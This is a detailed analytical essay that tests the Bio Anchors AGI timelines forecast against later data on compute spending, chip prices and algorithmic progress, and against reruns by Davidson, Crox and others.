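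AI companies have not run short of money or chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed for a hundred days, it could perform 5×10^27 FLOP, a level that Cotra's curve doesn't reach until 2029.

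Companies have spent much of the money on chips to serve customers and, increasingly, to do research, rather than on one enormous training run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5, while its projected spending on research computation rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says that small experiments are essential before a developer commits to a long and costly run.

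Cotra allowed for experiments by estimating that a whole project would cost two to ten times as much as its final training run. OpenAI's research budget for 2025 was well over ten times the cost of the largest known run, though it covered more than one model. A forecast of the largest single run now covers less of what the companies are doing than it did in 2020.

### The superforecasters' much lower numbers

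Cotra's spending forecast looked aggressive at the time. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. About 30 of them answered the questions that correspond to Cotra's inputs. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the high end of their range was $70 million. Their answers for 2050 implied that spending would double only every 8.4 years.

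*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* noted in 2023 that the $35 million forecast was already wrong. At the growth rate the forecasters expected, the largest training run would have cost about $300 million in 2050. Developers had spent roughly that much on a single run by 2025 or 2026.

Some of the reasons Hadshar collected from the teams were sensible. One team thought training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Others expected technology companies to cut their budgets, or thought developers were running out of text to train on. Several expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to make large budgets unnecessary, but companies used the savings to train larger models and also increased their spending. On the price question, many forecasters made the more basic mistake of relying on an outdated Wikipedia article, and predicted future prices higher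 than those already available.

The model is also sensitive to these inputs. If Cotra's distribution for the required computation is kept, the superforecasters' median inputs give a 20% chance that the computation is affordable by 2050, compared with 46% using hers, and move the median to about 2090. Their spending forecasts account for more of this difference than any other input. The superforecasters had two more years of evidence than Cotra and were forecasting a nearer date, but their forecasts were much less accurate. This favours her method of asking what companies could afford and would want to buy, at least for the first five years.

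### Does the model only restate Moore's law?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that the whole report depended on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but people often use the term loosely for the falling price of computation. If that price falls for long enough, somebody will eventually be able to afford any amount of computation, even enough to rerun evolution, so the biology would add little to the conclusion.

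Alexander replies that he never entirely understood this objection. He writes that the model does assume Moore's law lasts long enough, but it also assumes that no meteor hits the Earth first, and it is still useful because it calculates a date given such assumptions. He adds that AGI now looks likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the issue didn't end up mattering much.

The comparison with a meteor is weak because the date stays the same if no meteor arrives, whereas the speed at which computation gets cheaper helps set the date. Between 2025 and 2052, cheaper computation contributes the largest factor to Cotra's projection, about 1,800. Higher spending contributes about 540, and the necessary algorithmic gain is between 80 and 260. If the price of computation stayed at its 2025 level, the same spending and algorithms would be equivalent to only 2×10^31 to 6×10^31 FLOP in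 2052, which is roughly what the short-horizon hypothesis requires and far below the middle of the whole distribution. Nostalgebraist was right that a forecast of the 2050s depended heavily on chips getting cheaper for three more decades.

The objection is much weaker for what has happened since. Epoch AI finds that training computation has grown by 4.4 times a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending. Since 2020 it has grown fivefold a year, and better hardware explains only a fifth to a quarter of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Alexander is therefore right that Moore's law has mattered little so far. Whether it will matter later depends on how long spending can keep rising, because a company that has reached its budget limit can get more computation only from cheaper chips or more time. Alexander claims that AGI will come first, but that is also a forecast.

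Alexander does accept a broader version of the criticism. He thinks nostalgebraist's deeper point was that a model that looked complicated could depend on one or two rough guesses, and that nostalgebraist mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing as another example.

### What limits further growth

The length of a training run is the easiest limit to predict. A developer that trains for too long is stuck with old methods and chips, and a rival that starts later with better ones can overtake it. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that the largest runs will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. Increases in run length have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers would have to add chips faster to keep computation growing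 at the same rate.

For now, the leading companies can do this by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies start with a combined 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, which gives them about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is now growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

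Customers also want the same chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate that the world's capacity to generate text with AI is growing three to four times a year, while demand is growing about ten times a year. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by around 30% in early 2026. Buyers were paying more for computation even as chips became more efficient. Cotra's forecast cannot represent this because it assumes that the price of computation falls steadily.

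Whether financing will limit growth is harder to judge. Five of the largest cloud companies were on course to spend more on equipment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. Epoch AI has nonetheless argued, based on Anthropic's case, that financing probably won't be the first thing to stop the growth. Total investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of American GDP. That doesn't breach Cotra's cap of 1%, which applies to a single training run, but it is more than three times the share of GDP spent on Apollo in an average peak year, which was about 0.9%. Once the leading companies can no longer take over chips from others, fourfold yearly growth would require investment to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

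So the slowdown that Cotra expected in 2025 may arrive a few years late. If the largest training run grew fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level until 2028 and then slowed to her rate, physical compute would be between three and four years ahead of her projection. If the fast growth lasted until 2030, compute would be about seven years ahead.

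## Algorithmic progress, the input the essay blames

Cotra's projections of spending and chip prices gave nearly the right physical compute for 2025 and 2026. Alexander puts most of her error on A, the gain from better algorithms. Researchers usually measure this gain by choosing a fixed level of performance and working out how much less computation developers need to reach it as the years pass. If the computation halves every m months, the yearly gain is

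2^(12/m).

A halving every 12 months is a twofold yearly gain. The 30% a year that Alexander attributes to Cotra means a halving about every 32 months. The 200% he compares it with is a threefold yearly gain, or a halving about every seven and a half months. Over ten years, the slower rate cuts the requirement by a factor of 14 and the faster one by a factor of 59,000.

### Six image classifiers

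Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by the OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown. They worked with ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs used to test image classifiers. Their benchmark was AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. For 79.1% of the test photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label.

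Hernandez and Brown trained later networks from published code until each matched AlexNet, and counted the FLOP this took. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less computation than AlexNet, and the next three record-holders needed 11, 21 and 25 times less. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and half as much computation per pass. Across these six networks, the trend is for the computation needed to halve every 16 months, which means efficiency grows about 1.7-fold a year.

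Small choices changed the result a good deal. When the researchers smoothed the schedule for slowing training, measured efficiency often rose two- to fourfold, with little effect on final accuracy. Stopping AlexNet's training after 62 passes instead of 90 would have lowered its accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but the measured 44-fold efficiency gain would have been 30-fold.

Algorithmic efficiency improved much faster on other tasks. In machine translation, the Transformer, a newer type of network, matched a three-year-old system with 1/61 of the computation, which means the computation needed halved every six months. Individual research groups improved efficiency eightfold in a year on the game of Go and fivefold in two months on the video game Dota.

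Hernandez and Brown also thought that their 44-fold estimate was probably too low. Their method measures progress only after somebody first reaches a given level of performance, so it misses the advances that made that level reachable. Matching AlexNet with the methods of 2010, for example, might have taken an enormous amount of computation. They suggested that new capabilities could represent a hundredfold gain or more that their method didn't count.

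### How Cotra slowed the rate

Alexander quotes Cotra's explanation at length in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* She wrote that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and spent less time on it than on any other main component of the model. Her only other source was Katja Grace's 2013 study of six fields, mostly outside machine learning. She relied on Christiano's summary of the study, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months.

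Her halving times of two to three and a half years, equal to a gain of 1.2 to 1.4 times a year, are slower than the rate Hernandez and Brown had found. She had two reasons:

- Image classification is a narrow problem with a clear score, so many researchers could work directly on improving it. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could work directly on making one cheaper. Any savings would have to come from progress on other tasks.
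- A transformative model might need several partly separate skills, such as vision, language and motor control. Halving its cost might require progress on all of them.

Cotra said there was "massive room for judgment" here and expected many readers to change her numbers.

Cotra's reasons are sensible, but her main source contained an argument for adjusting in the opposite direction. Hernandez and Brown expected efficiency to improve faster before a capability first appears than afterwards, and nobody had yet reached transformative AI. Cotra did recognise breakthroughs that make an impossible training run feasible, but she treated them as a separate kind of progress from the steady yearly rate.

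Her adjustment accounts for only about 30% of the gap between her figure and Alexander's, measured in orders of magnitude. Without it, she would have used 1.7 times a year instead of 1.3, which is still far below his figure of three. The other 70% comes from the 16-month halving time.

Cotra also set a ceiling on the total gain under each hypothesis, which Alexander doesn't discuss. If, for example, better algorithms could reduce a requirement a hundredfold at most, progress would reach that ceiling in about 20 years with a halving every three years, but in a little over four years at threefold a year. Anyone who puts a faster rate into her model therefore has to decide whether to raise the ceilings too.

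### Is progress slow only on easy tasks?

Alexander explains the low number by citing later research, which found that the apparent speed of progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Researchers have already found the easy improvements for a task like matching AlexNet, which is an easy one, while work at the frontier of AI still has plenty of room to improve.

He appears to mean Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), which contains a very similar claim about a factor of ten. But that paper compares different levels of accuracy on a single task, ImageNet. The table gives its halving times, where accuracy is the share of images that the network's first guess gets right. The yearly gains follow from the formula above.

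| Accuracy to reach | Halving time in months | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000 |

The factor of ten comes entirely from the last row. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time shortens by only about 30%. A 250,000-fold yearly gain can't describe ordinary research. Erdil and Besiroglu explain that early networks might need almost unlimited computation to match the best recent ones. Nearly all of the improvement then counts as algorithmic, for reasons unrelated to low-hanging fruit.

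The table also doesn't explain why Hernandez and Brown found such slow progress. AlexNet's accuracy is about 63% by this measure, and at that level Erdil and Besiroglu already estimate a gain of about threefold a year, the speed Alexander assigns to the frontier. Their preferred estimate for ImageNet as a whole is that the required compute halves every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They suspect that part of the disagreement comes from method. Hernandez and Brown retrained old networks with modern software, which may have improved those networks' performance, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu used the originally published results.

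Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder target, ResNet-50, a 2015 network with 92.9% accuracy on the five-guess measure. The compute needed to match it halved every 17 months, almost the same rate as for AlexNet. Their translation results, however, suggest that rates differ a lot between tasks. So Alexander is right that six image classifiers were a poor guide to the frontier, but there is only weak evidence that this was because the task was easy.

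### Estimates from language models

The threefold figure goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula for how badly each one predicts text:

error = a / (N × e^(g·t))^α + b / (D × e^(h·t))^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data and t is time in years. The error falls as developers use more parameters or data. It also falls over time because better methods make parameters and data more effective, at rates g and h respectively. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two rates together give the growth in effective compute.

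The fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which means efficiency grew 2.7 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives two to six times a year, from a 2024 study. Ho and colleagues' rough extrapolation from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, about three times what a halving every 8.4 months would produce. They warned that they couldn't see even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data.

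The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this assumption can distort the estimate. Developers test their methods on small models before deciding how much data to use on a large one. If those with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes the methods' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If good methods let developers use less data, the fit overestimates progress. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, moderate selection of the first kind produced an estimate of 16.5%, and moderate selection of the second kind produced 93%.

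Whitfill then roughly estimated the actual error. Experiments that hold the methods fixed put β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues had estimated about 0.04. Because the calculation divides by β, the rate could be nine times too high. If that applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be over six years and even Cotra would have been too optimistic. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many reasons, and Ho and colleagues had blamed the size of the models in their data. A separate estimate that Whitfill co-wrote again came to about three times a year, with a range of 2 to 40. The note gives good reason to distrust the precision of these fits, but it is only weak evidence for a rate as slow as Cotra's.

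Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of performance. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b,

where b represents the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family of Meta's Llama models, since each family shares its methods. On average k was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. A small change in k has a large effect on this result. The Llama 2 family gives a gain of four and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

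Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that progress shared across the field cut the computation needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a factor of roughly 3.5 a year. On a mathematics benchmark, the factor was 11.

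They also analyzed the best models separately from the rest. Computation explained 80% to 90% of the best models' performance and grew almost 5,000-fold over the period. That figure exaggerates the role of computation, because the best early model in their data was Llama 2, even though OpenAI had already released GPT-4. Among the other models, the smallest training run that could reach a low score shrank 50-fold if they counted only major developers, and about 8,000-fold if they included small ones.

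Estimates of this kind of catching up can be very high. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Scher drew a line through the models that had reached each level of capability with the least computation. Such lines often rest on a handful of models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from those two models alone would give a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times, a year.

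Anson Ho, who led two of these studies, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published on 25 February 2026, thirteen days after Alexander's essay. Ho's rough guess was that algorithmic progress was about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it was between 2 and 50 times. Ho also reported that updated data had widened the 2024 study's interval to between 1.5 and 64.

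| Estimate | Level of performance | Yearly gain | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 | none |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3, later 1.5 to 64 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score | about 3.5 | none |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Score across 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 |
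| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training, by judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 |

Cotra's 1.2 to 1.4 is below every central estimate in the table, which strongly supports Alexander's claim that her estimate was too slow. His figure of three is much less certain and may be too low. The difference between three and ten is half an order of magnitude per year, more than four times the total rate he attributes to Cotra.

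### Gains that appear only at large scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing modern improvements one at a time from a small Transformer and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements had less than a twofold effect. All of them together, including the Transformer itself, gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain.

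But the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. At a more demanding level of performance, the LSTM needed 29 times as much computation, and the researchers calculated a gain of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017. Extending the curves to 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, gave a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training data multiplied that by 3.7, and everything else multiplied it by 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold over eleven years, or 2.1-fold a year.

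If this is right, much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from using two old ones at larger scale. The measured rate then depends on which model is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger Transformers with one modern improvement that always halves the computation needed. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with the LSTM, but doesn't grow when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

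The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the result for 2023 extrapolates the curves by about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out everything invented after 2023. Epoch AI accepts that scale matters but points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training computation, which better data explains more easily.

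Dependence on scale would be a problem for Cotra's formula, which multiplies physical compute by A as though the two were independent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with an extreme case, in which

effective compute = min(A, T) × T,

and T is physical compute. While A is larger than T, ten times more physical compute gives a hundred times more effective compute. An analyst using the standard formula would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though nobody had improved one. Once T is larger than A, further physical compute brings only the ordinary gain.

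In that case, the spending slowdown Cotra expected would also slow A, so a forecaster couldn't safely combine her spending curve with a threefold algorithmic gain measured during a boom. The same paper offers a less worrying interpretation. Researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more computation each year. If computation stopped growing, they might look for other kinds of improvement and find them.

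### Better data, smaller models and longer answers

The word "algorithmic" is misleading. Cleaner or more relevant training text also lets a model learn more from the same computation, and Ho and colleagues said in 2024 that their method couldn't distinguish this from the effect of a better algorithm. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounted for most of the progress, though he saw signs that changes in algorithms had begun to contribute more.

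For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. Newer text cut the computation needed for a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both cut it by a factor of only 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years.

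That is close to the rate Hernandez and Brown found for images, and not far above Cotra's. Patel and Han give several reasons why their estimate is lower than others. They used at most 10^19 FLOP, too little for some methods to help, and they didn't test training on text written by other models. They also think the main value of new recipes was to make very large training runs possible, which a comparison of small runs can't measure.

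Cotra's formula doesn't depend on why the requirement falls, but the reason matters for predicting whether it will keep falling. Most of the text collections Patel and Han tested were selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can filter a fixed archive only so many times. A transformative model might also need data the web doesn't contain, such as records of long projects. Cotra's original worry about relying on progress in other tasks was similar.

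Some measured savings would not help the first developer of a transformative model. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and used 3% of the computation. Analysts usually count only the small model's training run, so this looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold. But someone has to train the larger model first, and the first transformative model would have no equally capable teacher. Catch-up rates like Scher's therefore don't belong in A, even if they are accurate.

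The falling cost of running models doesn't either. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper led by Gundlach, estimates that better algorithms make it about three times cheaper each year to get answers of a given quality from openly available models. This happens to match the usual figure for training, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against reading such agreement as confirmation, and attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation. People still mix running and training estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pools four estimates of efficiency, including this one for running language models, the 2024 one for training them and the nine-month halving time for image classifiers.

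Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, are harder to classify. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the gain as equal to that of the Transformer on some benchmarks, and Ho's review puts it at roughly tenfold on tests of science and mathematics. Counted as a reduction in training computation, a tenfold gain would equal two years of progress at Alexander's rate. But a reasoning model also uses far more computation for each answer, which offsets part of that reduction. Whether this test-time compute is also a new paradigm is a separate dispute. The additional training that produces reasoning uses computation too, and developers have published too little about how much for anyone to calculate a reliable trend. Anthropic estimated that progress in this later stage of training is also threefold a year, but it called the estimate informal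 and gave no reasoning for it.

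## What the model predicts when its inputs are changed

Alexander bases his diagnosis on a table in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that compares the yearly growth Cotra and Davidson assumed with the growth in Epoch AI's data. The last column below, which is not in his table, shows how much of the gap between Cotra's total and Epoch AI's comes from each input.

| Yearly multiple | Cotra | Davidson | Epoch AI | Share of the gap |
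|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 13% |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 5% |
| Length of training run | – | – | 1.5 | 27% |
| Physical compute (product of the above) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 45% |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 55% |
| Effective compute | 2.4 | 2.3 | 10.7 | 100% |

Cotra's inputs imply that effective compute grows about 2.4-fold a year. Alexander writes that she and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth, but that is Epoch AI's figure for physical compute alone, which he uses correctly a few paragraphs earlier. If effective compute had grown 3.6-fold a year in her model, its median forecast would have been around 2039.

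The slip makes algorithms look more important than they were. The real gap is a factor of 4.5 a year, but dividing 10.7 by 3.6 gives 3.0, exactly Epoch AI's figure for algorithmic progress, so a reader who compares the two totals would conclude that algorithms explain the whole gap. Because the inputs multiply, the gap is fairly split using logarithms, which attributes about 55% of it to algorithms and about 45% to physical compute. More than half of the physical part comes from longer training runs.

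Cotra's spending figure already included run length, so her 1.4 should be compared with the product of Epoch AI's spending and run-length figures, which is 2.55. That product is close to the 2.4 that Cottier and colleagues found for growth in the cost of training runs. By this comparison, spending accounts for 40% of the gap, and Cotra looks close on spending only because the table splits one trend into two rows. The run-length trend is also fairly rough. Epoch AI estimated it by fitting a line to the logarithm of training time for 38 models released after 2020.

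The 55% share due to algorithms depends on which estimates one uses. It falls to 45% with the fivefold yearly growth in physical compute that Epoch AI now reports. It rises to 75% with Ho's guess of tenfold algorithmic progress and the table's other figures.

### Correcting one input at a time

Alexander claims that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. A short calculation can test this, using these assumptions:

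- The largest affordable run in 2025 is 4×10^26 FLOP and costs $1 billion, as Cotra projected.
- The requirement is 10^35 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020, which matches the twelve orders of magnitude in Alexander's essay.
- Physical compute grows from 2025 and algorithms improve from 2020, each at the constant rate in the table above.

The crossing year, y, is then the solution of

4×10^26 × g^(y − 2025) × a^(y − 2020) = 10^35,

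where g is the yearly growth in physical compute and a is the yearly gain from algorithms. Suppose only a is corrected, from 1.3 to 3. Five years of threefold gains make the 2025 run worth about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, which leaves six orders of magnitude to cross. Effective compute grows by about three quarters of an order of magnitude a year, so the crossing comes eight years later, in 2033.

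Cotra's caps on spending (1% of GDP) and on the total gain from better algorithms strongly affect the model's predictions. She capped the gain from algorithms at a factor of 100 for the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, 1,000 for the genome and medium-horizon hypotheses, 10,000 for the long-horizon hypothesis, and 100,000 for the evolution hypothesis. The table uses the cap of 1,000 because the middle of her distribution lies in the medium-horizon range.

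| Inputs corrected | No limits | With the spending cap | With both caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2046 | 2048 | 2049 |
| Algorithms only | 2033 | 2033 | 2049 |
| Physical compute only | 2037 | 2045 | 2045 |
| Both | 2031 | 2031 | 2044 |

The date in the top row is a few years earlier than Cotra's 2052, mainly because the calculation uses a single requirement instead of her whole distribution and lets spending grow at full speed until it reaches the cap. Starting from 3×10^34 FLOP instead of 10^35 makes the dates half a year to four years earlier.

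Without a spending cap, Alexander is right, because correcting algorithms alone gives a date within two years of the date from correcting both inputs. But correcting physical compute alone also removes nine of the fifteen years, so algorithmic progress was not the only input whose correction would have changed the conclusion. Adding the cap helps his case. At Epoch AI's growth rate, a developer reaches the cap of 1% of GDP in 2031, long before the crossing if algorithms improve by a factor of only 1.3 a year. Faster spending growth then has no effect on the crossing date, and the three years gained by correcting physical compute alone come entirely from cheaper chips.

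The cap on algorithmic progress nearly reverses the result. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they reach the cap, a thousandfold gain, in a little over six years, by 2026. After that, only more physical compute can close the remaining gap, which takes until the late 2040s under Cotra's assumptions about spending and prices, however fast algorithms improved earlier. A reader in 2020 who entered the correct rate into this simplified model but kept the cap would have got the same date as before. Cotra's actual spreadsheet may have been somewhat more responsive to the rate, since it covers six hypotheses with different caps, but the same obstacle applies to the hypotheses near its median.

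So the "one parameter" is two, how fast algorithms improve and how much they can improve in total. The caps on total improvement now look too low, though the evidence against them is no better than the evidence for the rate. Threefold yearly progress since 2020 would have produced about a 700-fold gain by 2026, and tenfold yearly progress a millionfold gain. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of the measured gain comes from using a few older ideas at larger scale, a thousandfold cap is harder to dismiss.

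The growth in training run length that Epoch AI reports cannot last either, because runs longer than about nine months stop being worthwhile. If runs stop lengthening in 2027 and developers don't make up the difference with more chips, correcting both inputs gives 2032 instead of 2031.

### Davidson's model of AI that speeds up AI research

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy lets growth rates change as AI improves, whereas Cotra fixed hers in advance. It mainly estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks people do, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that an organisation could profitably use the AI for a task within a year if it prioritised doing so.

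Davidson's simulation repeats the same steps over and over:

1. It multiplies spending, FLOP per dollar and the quality of algorithms to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. It converts that number into the share of tasks AI can perform. In Davidson's best-guess case, 10^32 FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and 10^36 for all of them.
3. It works out how much the automated tasks add to chip research, algorithm research and the wider economy.
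4. It uses the extra research and income to raise all three inputs for the next round.

In the third step, if AI does half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Running many more copies of the AI raises output further, but the tasks that still need people limit the increase, and Davidson estimates the total gain at two to eight times. Some tasks also need machines or, for algorithm research, computation to run experiments, so even unlimited AI workers would speed up research by only a limited amount.

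Davidson estimated the fourth step from history. Each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research has produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling of cumulative spending on algorithm research has produced about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. He also assumed that investors would "wake up" once AI could automate about 6% of tasks, and that the share of the world's AI computation going into the largest run would then triple every year until it reached a limit.

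Davidson used Cotra's distribution for the training requirement and got a median of 2043, compared with 2053 for Bio Anchors. AI's help with research and economic growth made the median about six years earlier, and faster growth in spending made it about two years earlier. Other changes made up the rest of the difference, though some of them pushed the date later. The median time from 20% to 100% automation was only three years.

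Davidson kept Cotra's slow algorithmic progress, a doubling every two and a half years, even though he noted that most measurements gave one to two years. He estimated that assuming faster progress would bring AGI forward by two to five years. This is the closest thing to a direct test of Alexander's claim in a full model, and the effect is much smaller than the 13 years in the simple calculation. Davidson had a smaller correction in mind, since doubling every year is still slower than tripling, but even a yearly doubling moves the date by nine years in the simple calculation. The remaining difference probably comes from the feedback. If AI does most of the research near the end, the last few orders of magnitude go by quickly whatever the starting rate.

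### How Crox got to 2030

Alexander writes that when Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's estimate for AGI was 2030. He doesn't mention that Crox, besides changing the growth rates, also cut the training requirement by a factor of 5,000.

For the growth rates, Crox raised spending on training to 2.5 times a year. He also wanted algorithms to improve threefold a year, but Davidson's model has no setting for that rate, because it calculates progress from research effort. Crox kept the historical return of 1.25 doublings per doubling of effort and made effort grow 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. In total, effective compute grew about twelvefold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original. These changes moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. (The 2040 is Crox's starting point from the interactive version of the model, and differs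 from Davidson's published median of 2043.)

For the second change, Crox started by estimating that 2024 models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could automate between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research, with 2.5% as his central figure. He based this partly on tests by METR, in which such models did about as well as human experts on research engineering problems when both had about four hours. He admitted that the percentage was hard to ground in data.

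Crox then estimated the effective compute of those systems at about 10^27 FLOP, measured in terms of 2022 algorithms. Developers had not published the size of o1 or Claude, so he inferred their size from the prices charged for them. Davidson had guessed that going from 1% to 100% automation would take about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Applying this guess from a starting point of 2.5% gave 2×10^32 FLOP for full automation, compared with Davidson's best guess of 10^36.

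| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
| Requirement cut to 2×10^32 FLOP | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The lower requirement alone moved the date further than the faster growth did. The 2030 date Alexander quotes is the average of three scenarios Crox built afterwards, some with slowing growth. Full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028 in the central scenario, 2026 in the aggressive one and 2035 in the conservative one.

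Crox considered the requirement fairly robust because starting from 1% instead of 2.5% raises it only to about 5×10^32 FLOP. That holds as long as the full gap is six orders of magnitude, but Davidson's own range for just the part from 20% to 100% was one to eight orders of magnitude. When Crox widened the full gap to eight orders of magnitude in his conservative scenario, the requirement rose to 10^35 FLOP, back in the middle of Cotra's distribution.

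Alexander argues that Cotra's anchors were about right and her growth rates wrong, but the Crox calculation he cites reaches 2030 only by replacing the anchors' estimate with a much lower one, which undermines his use of it as evidence. His conclusion can still hold in Cotra's simpler model, where correcting both growth rates and removing the cap on algorithms gives 2031 with her requirement unchanged. The two calculations agree more closely than they appear to. Putting Davidson's 10^36 FLOP and 2022 starting point into the simple formula, with both growth rates corrected and the spending cap in place, gives 2034, almost the same as Crox. The extra years come from Davidson's higher requirement.

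### Earlier reruns also lowered the requirement

Several people had already found much earlier dates by changing Cotra's inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, recalls setting each parameter in her spreadsheet to what he believed when it came out, and getting a median of around 2030. He admired the framework and thought discussions of timelines should start from it. He mainly disagreed about the distribution for the compute requirement, which he thought should be substantially lower, and he also worried that the requirement would fall faster than she projected. He does not give his individual settings in that recollection, so we can't tell from it how much each change contributed.

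Marius Hobbhahn, now at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, did publish his settings, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). He gave an aggressive version, a best guess, and an "independent impression" that allowed for wars, pandemics and other things outside the model.

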